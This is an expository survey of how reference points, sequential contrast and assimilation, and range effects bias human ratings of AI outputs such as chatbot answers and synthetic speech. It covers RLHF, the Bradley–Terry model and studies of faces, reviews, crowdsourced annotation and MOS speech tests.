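# Reference points and contrast effects in human ratings of AI outputs

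## How people rate AI outputs, and what judging by a fixed standard would mean

AI developers ask people to judge outputs such as chatbot answers, summaries, synthetic speech and the movements of a simulated robot. They use these judgements to compare models, and often to train the next one. In both cases, they usually assume that a rater applies much the same standard to every output. But a rater may instead judge each output against a reference point, the level of quality they happen to have in mind at the time, which can change.

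Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The chatbot gives a fair answer, which is to blot the stain and use cold water and a little detergent, but it leaves out the advice to test the detergent on a hidden patch first. One rater, scoring from 1 to 5, reads this answer after three poor ones, one of which recommends bleach. Another rater, with the same instructions and tastes, reads the same answer after three excellent ones that all mention the hidden patch. If the first rater gives it a 4 and the second gives it a 2, something other than the text has affected the scores.

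### From judgements to a trained model

In a pointwise rating, the rater gives a score or label to one output on its own. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply collects pointwise ratings with only two values. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training from human feedback, includes an example of each format. An annotator gives "4 / 5" to a sentence about Paris in the pointwise example, and prefers answer B about Paris to answer A in the pairwise one.

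Raters comparing two answers can also indicate how much better one is. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Some projects mix formats. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), one well-known project had people score a group of answers from 1 to 5 and then rank them all. Developers commonly discard much of this detail before training by reducing each pair to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The "chosen" answer is the one judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

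Both formats have drawbacks. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that pointwise ratings make it hard to distinguish outputs of similar quality, while a bare preference carries little information about the rater's reasons. Pointwise ratings also need a scale that means the same thing on every occasion. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which used language models as raters, had to define a scale in its pointwise instructions but not in its pairwise ones. That scale was defined relative to the population of replies under study, so it still relied on a kind of reference point.

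Human judgements reach the finished model by way of a second model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence, which gives the method its name: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Next they collect people's comparisons of model answers to the same prompts, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. This is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally they adjust the original model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, so that it produces answers with high scores from the reward model. The quantity to maximise is

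average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy might drift into odd regions where the reward model gives high scores to bad answers.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily takes the reward as given, as in a game, where the environment supplies it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead assumed a human overseer who could compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. In the final stage of training, the policy is therefore trained to maximise an estimate of what people would prefer, and any systematic distortion in their judgements can become part of the target.

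### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The scores s(A) and s(B) represent the quality of each answer. They can be positive or negative, and nobody observes them directly. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is higher by 1, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%.

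Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering a penalty for each pair, −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the formula to a 1929 proposal by Ernst Zermelo for chess competitions. Bradley's own interest came from sensory testing, including taste tests, where there was "no natural measuring scale". In the original notation, each item has a positive "worth", and its chance of beating another item is its worth divided by the sum of their worths. The score s used above is the logarithm of the worth.

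In the model, only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the comparisons don't determine where the scale's zero lies. This is harmless within one connected set of comparisons, but less so when a developer pools data from successive training rounds.

The other property is that an answer has the same score whichever answer it is compared with. Four answers form six pairs, and a model without this restriction could give each pair its own probability. Bradley–Terry has to derive all six probabilities from four scores, only three of which are free because the zero is arbitrary. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a quality in C that raters notice only when A is beside it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference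 Alignment* (2026) calls it a "strong assumption" that a single reward determines human preference.

The model does allow for inconsistency. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each response as having a hidden reward, with random noise added, so a rater may choose A today and B tomorrow without contradicting the model. But the model excludes choices that change systematically with the context in which the responses are shown.

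### Two hypotheses about the score

The wine-stain case can now take a more exact form. Let y be an output and q(y) its quality by the rater's own lights. Let c be the context: everything about the occasion other than the output itself. Under a fixed standard,

average rating of y in context c = f(q(y))

where f is a rule that gives higher ratings to better outputs. The context appears on the left and has no effect on the right. Under reference dependence,

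average rating of y in context c = f(q(y) − r(c))

where r(c) is the reference point, which varies with the context. The rater responds to how far the output lies above or below that point.

A rater can have a fixed standard in this sense without having a good one, for example by always taking one point off for bullet lists. Raters can also disagree with each other, and one rater's judgments can vary from day to day, as long as the variation has nothing to do with context. The rule f can be nonlinear, as in prospect theory, an account of choice from behavioural economics in which falling short of the reference point weighs more than exceeding it by the same amount.

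Several things could set the reference point, and more than one may be at work in the same session:

- The output that the rater read just before may serve as the measure for the current one.
- A rater who has seen a whole batch may place each output between the worst and the best in it, so that the best earns a 5 even if it is mediocre.
- The instructions or the interface may supply an anchor, meaning a number, example or suggestion that the rater sees before judging.
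- Someone who believes that a famous new model wrote the answer may expect more from it.
- A rater who has followed one model for some time may judge it against its own earlier behaviour, and so stop rewarding something that once counted as progress.

These possible reference points would produce different patterns in the ratings. If only the previous output matters, its influence should fade after an item or two. If the range of the batch matters, adding a few terrible outputs at the start could raise the scores of everything after them. An expectation can affect even the first rating, before the rater has seen any other output to compare it with.

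### Contrast and assimilation

Context can move a judgement in either direction. In a contrast effect, the judgement moves away from the items used for comparison, so a fair answer looks poor after excellent ones and good after poor ones. In an assimilation effect, the judgement moves towards those items, so the same answer looks better alongside excellent ones.

Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, illustrate assimilation and contrast with attempts at persuasion. In their example of assimilation, someone who expects peaceful atomic power in five years hears that experts think it will take at least ten, and revises the estimate to six or seven. Under other conditions, the person rejects the message and holds more firmly to the original view. Sherif and his colleagues liken this response to contrast. They hypothesized that an anchor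 at or just beyond the end of the range being judged draws judgements toward it, while a remote anchor pushes them away.

As an invented example, suppose a rater using a five-point scale gives a 3 to any answer exactly at their reference point, and adds or removes one point for each unit of quality above or below it. If three poor answers pull the reference point down to 2.4, a fair answer of quality 3 gets a rating of 3.6. If three excellent answers raise the reference point to 3.6, the same answer gets 2.4. The ratings differ by 1.2 points even though the text hasn't changed. Assimilation would reverse the two ratings.

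Bless and Schwarz (2010) offer a more natural account of assimilation than a shift in the reference point, which would have to fall after excellent answers. In their model, a judgement needs both a mental picture of the thing judged and a standard to compare it with, and both depend on the information most accessible at the time. Assimilation, in which the judgement moves towards the context, occurs when the context affects the picture, as when a reader who has just read three careful answers assumes that the next one is careful too. If the context enters the standard instead, it pushes the judgement away.

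### A changed opinion or a changed use of the scale

The rater who gave the fair answer a 2 after three excellent ones could have reached that score in two ways. Perhaps the excellent answers showed what a good answer contains, and the fair one now seems thin, so the rater's opinion of it has changed. Or perhaps the rater thinks as well of it as before, but has already used 4 and 5 for better answers and wants to leave a visible gap, so only the use of the scale has changed.

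Birnbaum, a psychologist who studied context effects in judgement, separated the two possibilities by treating a rating as the product of two steps:

output → impression → rating

The impression is how good the output seems to the rater, which Birnbaum calls its "scale value". A "judgment function" turns that impression into a number. Context may change either the impression or the judgment function. Lynch, Chakravarti and Mitra (1991) raise the same question in the subtitle of *Contrast Effects in Consumer Judgments*, which asks whether the changes are in mental representations or in the anchoring of rating scales.

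The distinction matters because only a changed opinion can alter which output the rater prefers. Suppose output A makes a better impression on the rater than output B. Using the scale more strictly might lower their scores from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2, or to 2 for both. But it can't put B above A, as long as the rater applies the same scale to both and gives higher numbers to better impressions. It also can't affect a direct choice between A and B, which doesn't use the scale.

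A changed opinion can reverse the order, though it need not. If context lowers the rater's view of A and B by the same amount, the loss cancels:

[q(A) − r(c)] − [q(B) − r(c)] = q(A) − q(B)

Earlier answers can reverse a rater's preference between A and B only if they affect the two unequally. For example, a rater who ordinarily prefers a thorough answer, A, to a brief one, B, may value brevity more after an hour of rambling answers and choose B. Because the rater gives no numerical scores, this reflects a change in the preference itself rather than misuse of a scale.

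Changes in how raters use the scale can still do damage when developers treat the ratings as measurements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that learn by regression from those that use the Bradley–Terry approach. A regression model learns to predict the ratings themselves, so if the same answer gets a 4 in one batch and a 2 in another, the model is trained on both numbers as facts about the answer.

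Ratings can also produce false preferences. Lambert describes one way to build preference pairs, which is to match the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Suppose the fair answer got its 4 among poor answers, while a slightly better answer to the same prompt got a 3 among excellent ones. A rater who saw the two together would pick the better one, but the constructed pair would label it "rejected", and the reward model would learn a preference that no rater held.

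Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer also brings a rating scale back into pairwise data. Lambert's *Lecture 2* explains that the developers of Llama 2 required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains from it. With such a term, a rater who starts using "much better" more often changes the training target even while choosing the same answers as before.

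A shift in ratings alone therefore doesn't show what caused it. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* calls a change in how people answer "response bias", distinguishes it from a change in how they understand the thing they are judging, and uses changes in rank order to tell the two apart. If raters see both outputs each time and consistently favour A in one context and B in another, a stricter or more generous use of the scale cannot explain the reversal.

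## The influence of the output rated just before

The output a rater has just read is the easiest to study of the things that might set their reference point, because any list of ratings kept in order contains some evidence of its influence. Psychologists call influence from earlier items in a series a sequential effect. Some researchers report that a good item lowers the next item's rating, and others that it raises it. The findings differ partly because several things can carry over from one judgement to the next, and they don't all shift the rating in the same direction.

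### What carries over

The quality of the previous item can produce a contrast effect. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes an experiment by Parducci in which people rated how evil various acts were. People judged poisoning a neighbour's barking dog to be worse if they had just considered stealing a hotel towel than if they had just considered using guns on striking workers.

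The previous rating can also influence the next one, separately from the item it was given to. Someone who has just typed a 4 may type another, or may start from 4 and adjust too little. This is assimilation to the previous response. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) collects several explanations. People who feel unsure may repeat their last answer or use it as a reference point. The number may also stay in mind, even if it is irrelevant to the current item.

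Finally, a rater may expect each label to come up at a certain rate. Suppose someone is marking chatbot answers as safe or unsafe and believes that about half are unsafe. After five safe answers in a row, they may feel that an unsafe one is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that even a short random sequence should match the overall proportions. The expectation is reasonable if the rater knows that a batch of twenty contains exactly ten unsafe answers, but raters rarely know this. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) cites a 2016 study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue that found evidence of the fallacy among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

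When there are only two labels, the gambler's fallacy is hard to tell from contrast, since both make a repeated label less likely. But contrast should be stronger after a flagrantly unsafe answer than after a borderline one, even if the rater marked both as unsafe. The gambler's fallacy depends only on the labels, and should get stronger as a run of identical labels gets longer.

### A regression with separate weights

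In 1977 Jesteadt, Luce and Green proposed a regression for experiments on the perception of physical stimuli, which Huang and colleagues later applied to matters of taste. Written for a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, it is:

score now = 3 + a × (quality now − 3) + b × (previous quality − 3) + c × (previous score − 3) + noise

The weight a measures how strongly the rater responds to the current output. A negative b means contrast with the previous output, and a positive c means assimilation to the previous score. The gambler's fallacy would lower c, because it makes people avoid repeating the answer they just gave.

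When a = 1, b = −0.2 and c = +0.1, an output of quality 3 has an expected score of 3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.8 if it follows an output of quality 5 that the rater scored 5. If it follows an output of quality 1 scored 1, its expected score is 3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.2. If a harsh rater had given the output of quality 5 only a 3, the contrast effect would still subtract 0.4 but the previous score would add nothing, so the next output's expected score would be 2.6.

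In this model, outputs further back affect a rating only through earlier scores. The excellent output lowers the next output's score by 0.2, and a tenth of that change, 0.02, carries over to the output after that.

Estimating b and c separately requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the rater's own scores. Huang and colleagues obtained one by asking other people to rate photographs of men's faces. They analysed the ratings of 25 women, who scored 80 of the faces twice each, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 8. The average weights were 1.094 on the attractiveness of the current face, −0.226 on that of the previous face, and +0.213 on the previous rating. The weight on the previous face was negative for all 25 women (contrast), and the weight on the previous rating was positive for 24 of them (assimilation). A similar experiment with ringtones gave the same pattern.

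The two carry-over weights in the face experiment are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. If the previous face and the score the rater gave it were both one point above average, the expected change in the next score is −0.226 + 0.213, or a drop of about a hundredth of a point. Someone who looked only for an overall effect might conclude that the previous face did not influence how these women rated the next one.

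Kramer and Pustelnik (2021), in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, warn that regressions like this can go wrong because an attractive face usually also gets a high rating, which makes the influence of the previous face hard to separate from that of the previous rating. Huang and colleagues checked for this and found no serious problem in their data. According to Huang and colleagues, Pegors and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem by having participants rate attractiveness on one trial and darkness of hair on the next, so a high number on the previous trial didn't imply an attractive face. Attractiveness ratings moved towards the number the person had just given for hair and away from the attractiveness of the face they had just seen.

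Kramer and Pustelnik removed one influence at a time. In one task, 62 volunteers looked at a face for three seconds without rating it and then rated a second face from 0 to 9. Each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the rating of the second by 0.14 points. In the other task, the volunteers selected a number specified on the screen and then rated a face. Each extra point in that number raised the rating by only an estimated 0.02 points, and the evidence favoured no effect. So contrast can occur without an earlier rating. Assimilation may require an earlier rating that the person decided on, though Kramer and Pustelnik also consider other explanations, such as the absence of a preceding face.

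### What autocorrelation hides

Rating data from AI projects often contain only the scores and their order. An analyst can still ask whether high scores tend to follow high scores, which is called autocorrelation. Even if the analyst knows the quality of the current output and allows for it, the result is a single weight on the previous score:

net weight = c + b × m

where m is the average increase in the previous output's quality for each extra point in its score. If scores track quality perfectly, m is 1. If they are mostly noise, m is close to 0.

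With b = −0.2 and c = +0.1, a rater whose scores track quality perfectly has a net weight of −0.1, which looks like contrast. When m is 0.5, the net weight is zero and the rater seems to have no sequential bias. When m is 0.25, the net weight is +0.05, which looks like assimilation. All three raters have the same two biases and differ only in how accurately they score.

This formula also assumes that the outputs came in random order. If a batch contains all of a strong model's outputs followed by all of a weak model's, neighbouring outputs will be similar in quality and so will get similar scores, even if the rater applies a fixed standard. Controlling for the current output's quality removes this similarity in scores only to the extent that quality is measured accurately.

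In *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on language models as judges, a model judged 21 items in a single conversation. In one condition, the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, and the rate of "no" answers rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth position. *AMEL* attributes this drift to the model's record of its own answers. But the items were also becoming more negative, so a judge with no memory would also have said "no" more often. When positive and negative items alternated, the rate did not drift significantly with position.

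A similar problem arises in sport. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) reports that judges avoid extreme scores early in a series, and that gymnastics coaches exploit this by sending their best performer out last. Each gymnast therefore tends to follow someone of fairly similar ability, so consecutive scores would be correlated even if the previous performance had no influence on the judges. Avoiding early extremes is also a separate effect from the ones in the regression, because it depends on how many performances the judge has seen, not on how good the last one was.

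Pooling ratings from different raters can also make it look as if one score influences the next. If one rater gives mostly 4s and 5s and another gives mostly 1s and 2s, high scores will tend to follow high scores in the combined data, even though neither rater's last score affected the next. Analysts need to adjust for how high each rater generally scores before concluding that one rating influenced another.

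### Crowdsourced labels and machine translation

Mathur and colleagues looked for these effects in four language datasets annotated by paid online workers. They predicted each annotation from the worker's previous one while controlling for the right answer, so their estimates are net weights of the kind just described. The right answer came from experts in three of the datasets, and in the machine translation dataset it was the average score from at least fifteen workers.

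| What the workers judged | Form of the answer | Weight on the previous answer, better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | True or false | −0.169 |
| Which of two events happened first | One of two options | −0.567 |
| Emotions in news headlines | Numerical scale | −0.01, not significant |
| How much of the meaning a translation keeps | 100-point slider | +0.030 |

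The weights for the two-option tasks are on a different scale from the others because they describe changes in odds. If a worker has a 50% chance of answering "true" on an item after answering "false" on the last one, a last answer of "true" would lower that chance to about 46% with a weight of −0.169, and to about 36% with a weight of −0.567. Mathur and colleagues say that either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could be responsible. Across all workers, neither weight was statistically significant, possibly because some people gave the same label to everything in a batch.

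Sequential effects may have had little chance to appear in the headline task. Workers rated seven things about each headline, so six other answers came between one anger rating and the next.

The translation data are the closest of the four to ratings of AI outputs, since they are human scores of machine-written text. Workers saw batches of 100 sentence pairs, each with a machine translation beside a reference translation, apart from some pairs planted to check the workers' care. The slider returned to the middle before each judgement, so workers couldn't repeat a score by leaving it in place. Among good workers, the weight on the previous score was +0.030, compared with 0.741 on the consensus score for the current sentence. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the weights were 0.192 and 0.256, respectively.

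The net-weight formula predicts this result. Careless workers' scores contain little information about quality, so the contrast term is nearly zero and the tendency to repeat their previous score dominates. The result can't confirm this explanation, because careless workers may also have a stronger tendency to repeat scores.

For good workers the effect faded with practice. The weight was 0.044 in the first third of a batch, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were working out how to use the scale during the early sentences. The effect did not fade for the rejected workers.

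The weight of 0.030 may understate the effect. All the workers on a batch saw the sentences in the same order, so the consensus score used as a control probably contains some of the same bias. Mathur and colleagues also calculated that single workers scored sentences 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring sentence than after a low-scoring one. Averaging over fifteen workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them had read the same sentence just before.

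A gap of that size could change the ranking of translation systems if one system's output kept appearing after bad translations. Mathur and colleagues didn't expect this to happen often, since the systems appeared in random positions and the effects would tend to cancel in each system's average. The scores of individual sentences stay biased, though, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic metrics. A reward model trained on pointwise ratings has much the same problem, since it learns from the ratings of individual answers. Giving every rater a different random order would turn the bias into noise that averaging across raters can reduce.

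### Online reviews

Vinson and colleagues studied the same question outside any annotation task, using 2.2 million Yelp ratings of businesses and 4.2 million Amazon ratings of films and television (4.6 million elsewhere in the paper). They calculated how much each rating differed from the average of the reviewer's other ratings, then tested whether the reviewer's earlier ratings predicted this difference.

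Vinson and colleagues found contrast on both sites. On Yelp, each extra star in the previous review went with a rating about 0.16 to 0.17 stars lower. The figure was 0.08 to 0.09 for the review two back, 0.06 for three back, and 0.02 to 0.03 for seven back. On Amazon it was 0.16 for the previous review, 0.07 for two back, and 0.01 for seven back. Even at its strongest, the effect accounted for no more than about 3% of the variation. A one-star review raised the next rating by more than a five-star review lowered it. The researchers point out that reviews cluster at four and five stars, so a four-star review, rather than a three-star one, left the next rating unchanged.

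These reviewers were not randomly assigned to restaurants. Vinson and colleagues acknowledge that a person who has just had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully and get a better meal. Their rating would then go up because the meal was better.

Another problem with the calculation is that the average of a reviewer's other ratings includes the previous rating. If a reviewer has written only two reviews, a 5 and then a 2, the second rating departs from the average of the others by −3. In the reverse order, it departs by +3. The calculation therefore links higher previous ratings to lower departures even if the first review had no influence on the second. With more reviews, the previous rating makes up less of the average and the distortion shrinks, but the Yelp reviewers had written only about four reviews each on average.

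When Vinson and colleagues shuffled the reviews as a check, the effect disappeared. But shuffling can also break the link between the previous rating and the average that contains it, so the check may not rule out this distortion. It would also produce some of the fading, because only people with many reviews can have a review seven places back. The Yelp and Amazon figures are therefore better evidence that contrast exists in everyday ratings than of its size or duration.

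### Why some studies find assimilation and others contrast

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Separating the influence of the previous item from that of the previous score can reveal both effects at once, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Studies of autocorrelation detect only whichever effect is stronger.

The answer format seems to matter too. Vinson and colleagues describe laboratory work with tones and lines in which people's errors lean towards the previous stimulus when they identify exact magnitudes, but their answers lean away from it when they sort the same stimuli into categories such as small, medium and large. The annotation data fit this pattern fairly well, with negative weights for two-option labels and a positive one for the 100-point slider. Star ratings, which resemble categories, showed contrast.

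Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, proposed another account, in which judges assimilate the second performance to the first when they concentrate on what the two have in common. Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, describe evidence for this from gymnastics. Judges' scores showed assimilation when they believed that successive gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed that the countries differed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between neighbouring Olympic scores, because the effect changed with what the judges believed about the gymnasts.

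Similarity doesn't obviously predict every result. In *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, Kramer (2017) expected that scores might assimilate, as in earlier work on gymnasts, but divers at the 2012 and 2016 Games scored higher after a poor dive and lower after a good one. Kramer and Pustelnik also found contrast between faces, even though all were of young white women with neutral expressions. Anyone can call two items similar or different after seeing which way the scores went, so the similarity account is most useful when an experimenter controls similarity in advance.

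Viewing time may influence whether ratings show assimilation or contrast. In the studies of faces that Kramer and Pustelnik reviewed, assimilation appeared when people saw each face for up to a second, and contrast when they saw it for three seconds or more. One explanation is that prolonged viewing leaves an aftereffect, much as staring at a bright colour changes how the next one looks. Chang, Kim and Cho (2017) report an exception in *Sequential effects in preference decision*. Their participants viewed pairs of artistic photographs, mostly of scenery, without rating the first of each pair. In one experiment, they saw the first photograph for about three seconds and still liked the second more when the first was more appealing.

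Contrast can affect decisions that people care about, such as whom to date. In a study of speed dating, *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, Bhargava and Fisman (2014) found that people were less likely to say yes to a partner if the previous one had been more attractive. Only recent partners had this effect, and almost all of it came from men. The pattern didn't fit a quota on yeses, which, like the gambler's fallacy, would make people alternate between yes and no without changing how attractive anyone seemed. In a 2012 version of the study with the same title, Bhargava also reports that the effect was larger for partners of moderate attractiveness and became somewhat weaker with experience. If rating AI outputs is similar, middling answers would be affected most by the output rated just before.

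Evidence like this is unusual. Most research on contrast effects comes from controlled laboratory experiments, as Hartzmark and Shue note in *A Tough Act to Follow*, their study of financial markets.

### How far this applies to language-model outputs

Direct tests of this effect in people rating language-model answers are hard to find, and a brief search for one from 2025 or 2026 found none. Researchers do take precautions against it, as in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where people scored model answers from 1 to 5 beside an expert-approved reference answer. The study balanced the order of evaluations across participants and told them to do at most 60 per session. Balancing the order spreads any order effects evenly over the models but doesn't show how large they are.

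Some recent studies of sequence effects, including *AMEL* and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), use models as the judges or respondents. *Written Once, Read Differently* examines how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and suggests that the effects can differ between models and even between system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). This is a reason to test each automated judge separately, but it is weak evidence about human raters.

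For human scores on a numerical scale, the translation data are the best guide. They suggest a small pull towards the previous score among careful raters and a much larger one among careless ones. The effect may differ for chatbot answers. Translation workers had a reference translation for every sentence, which may have kept their standard steadier than that of someone judging open-ended advice. Chatbot answers also take longer to read than a sentence, which would make contrast more likely if the results on viewing time extend from faces to text. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from an experiment with photographs viewed for three seconds.

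The mix of tasks probably affects whether contrast occurs. In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues alternated faces with ringtones. The pleasantness of a ringtone had no detectable contrast effect on the rating of the next face, but the face's rating still shifted towards the number the person had given the ringtone. A rater who moves from a poem to a piece of computer code might likewise give the code a score closer to the poem's without judging it against the poem's quality. Contrast is more likely when successive outputs answer the same question, as in the wine-stain example.

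Choices between two options may also have this problem. The event-order task, which asked workers to pick one of two options, had a larger negative weight than the true-or-false task. Someone comparing pairs of chatbot answers might start to lean towards the right-hand answer after picking the left-hand one four times in a row. The size of the effect could be quite different for preferences, because they often have no correct answer and the event-order task did.

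These effects are far too small to explain the two-point gap in the wine-stain example. Even if the contrast weight of −0.226 from the face experiment applied to a five-point scale, with no assimilation to offset it, replacing the worst possible previous answer with the best would lower a rating by only about 0.9 points. A two-point gap would probably require a reference point that the rater had built from more than the last answer.

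## The influence of the range of quality in the test

Raters who place each output between the worst and the best in the batch tend to use the whole scale, even if every output is good. Researchers who study listening tests call this range-equalizing bias. It could produce a gap as large as the one in the wine-stain example, because a fair answer would rank last in a batch with three excellent answers and first in a batch with three poor ones.

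### From an average to a range

An older theory held that people judge each item against an average, which the psychologist Harry Helson called the adaptation level. Lockhead's *Context Defines Psychology* gives the example of a weight that people may judge light or heavy, depending on the context. In the simplest version of the theory, the adaptation level is the mean of everything the rater has seen in the session. In a batch of outputs with qualities 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 5.4, so the output of quality 6 should seem slightly better than average. In a batch of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 7.6, so an output of quality 6 should seem poor.

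Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory replaces the average with two other facts about the batch:

judgement = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (rank in the set)

The position in the range says how far the output lies from the worst towards the best. The rank in the set is the proportion of the other outputs that it beats. Both run from 0 to 1, and so does the weight w, which sets how much each one counts. Pollock, in *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, writes them out as follows and reports that experiments put w at about 0.5:

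position = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

rank = (place, counting up from the worst, − 1) / (number of outputs − 1)

On a five-point scale, the rating is 1 + 4 × judgement. With w = 0.5, the output of quality 6 gets very different ratings in the two batches:

| Qualities in the batch | Position of the 6 | Rank of the 6 | Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
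| 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.9 |

*Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) describes the theory as a compromise between two habits, dividing the range into equal steps and using every category on the scale equally often. A rater with only the second habit would give as many 1s as 5s, however similar the outputs were.

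The theory also predicts that removing the weakest outputs will spread out the ratings of the rest. If the 2 and the 4 are removed from the first batch, only 6, 7 and 8 remain. The 8 keeps its rating of 5, but the 7 falls from 4.2 to 3 and the 6 falls from 3.3 to 1. The gaps between the three ratings more than double, although the quality of the outputs hasn't changed.

### Winning the same money and enjoying it less

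The clearest illustration in Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* is a 1968 experiment with small sums of money. People turned over cards to win a few cents at a time and rated each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group's wins ranged from 1 to 21 cents, with most near the top of that range, while the other group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, with most near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents a card.

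The two groups gave average ratings of 4.5 and 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that range-frequency theory predicts with w = 0.5. If people had judged each win by its distance from the average, the satisfactions and disappointments would have cancelled out, and the two averages would have been the same.

The prediction comes from averaging the formula over the whole set. Ranks always average one half, so only the position in the range can shift the overall mean:

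average judgement = 0.5 + w × (average quality − midpoint of the range) / (width of the range)

An average of 14 cents is above 11, the midpoint of a range from 1 to 21, but below 17, the midpoint of a range from 7 to 27.

Parducci calculates that if the experimenter had raised half of the first group's 21-cent wins to 30 cents, the average rating would have fallen from 4.5 to 4.0, even though people would have won more money. By the same reasoning, adding a few excellent answers to a batch might lower its average rating.

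Parducci lists ten comparisons that show how far the rating of an unchanged item can move when the other items in the set change. The materials include squares of different sizes, sweet drinks and photographs of facial expressions. The rating of an item in the middle moved by between 11% and 42% of the length of the scale, which would be 0.4 to 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect of the previous item is usually a good deal smaller.

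Most of these experiments asked about simple physical quantities. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to rating written work, in which people evaluated hypothetical students from their exam scores. However, Masin and Busetto (2010), in *Tests of rating models*, describe an effect that appears when raters have an example for each end of the scale, and that neither Helson's model nor Parducci's can predict.

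Taken literally, range-frequency theory also predicts larger changes in ratings than are likely. The fair answer about the wine stain would get a 5 when it is the best of four answers and a 1 when it is the worst. Few people would rate it like that, because they remember some of the advice they have read before. Parducci treats the session as the whole context only in the simplest cases. We need data to determine how much the session matters for people with earlier experience, and the best data on AI outputs come from synthetic speech.

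### Re-testing the best voices

Speech researchers usually have listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the mean opinion score (MOS). They also hold regular competitions, and the organisers publish the recordings and ratings. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) combined English samples from 187 systems in a single test. Most of the systems came from competitions held between 2008 and 2020, and some of the "systems" were recordings of real people. Each of the 304 listeners, all native speakers of Japanese, rated one sample from every system.

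Within each competition, the systems ranked in nearly the same order as before. The rank correlation between old and new scores, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.98. But the typical change in a system's score ranged from 0.23 points in one competition to 0.77 in another. A correlation doesn't reflect changes like these because it stays high when all the scores fall together or spread out evenly.

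In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) used this large test as the baseline for an experiment on range. They sorted the 187 systems by score and ran four new tests, on the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 respectively. They kept each listener's session at roughly 180 samples by playing more from each system as the number of systems fell. Each of the 200 new listeners could take part only once, so a standard formed in one test could not affect their ratings in another.

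| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (the baseline) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

The score of the system that had done best among the 2011 entries in the baseline test fell the most, by 1.28 points, from 4.12 to about 2.84. No listener in the baseline had given a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. Of the 55 possible pairs of these systems, the number with a statistically significant difference rose from 2 to 25.

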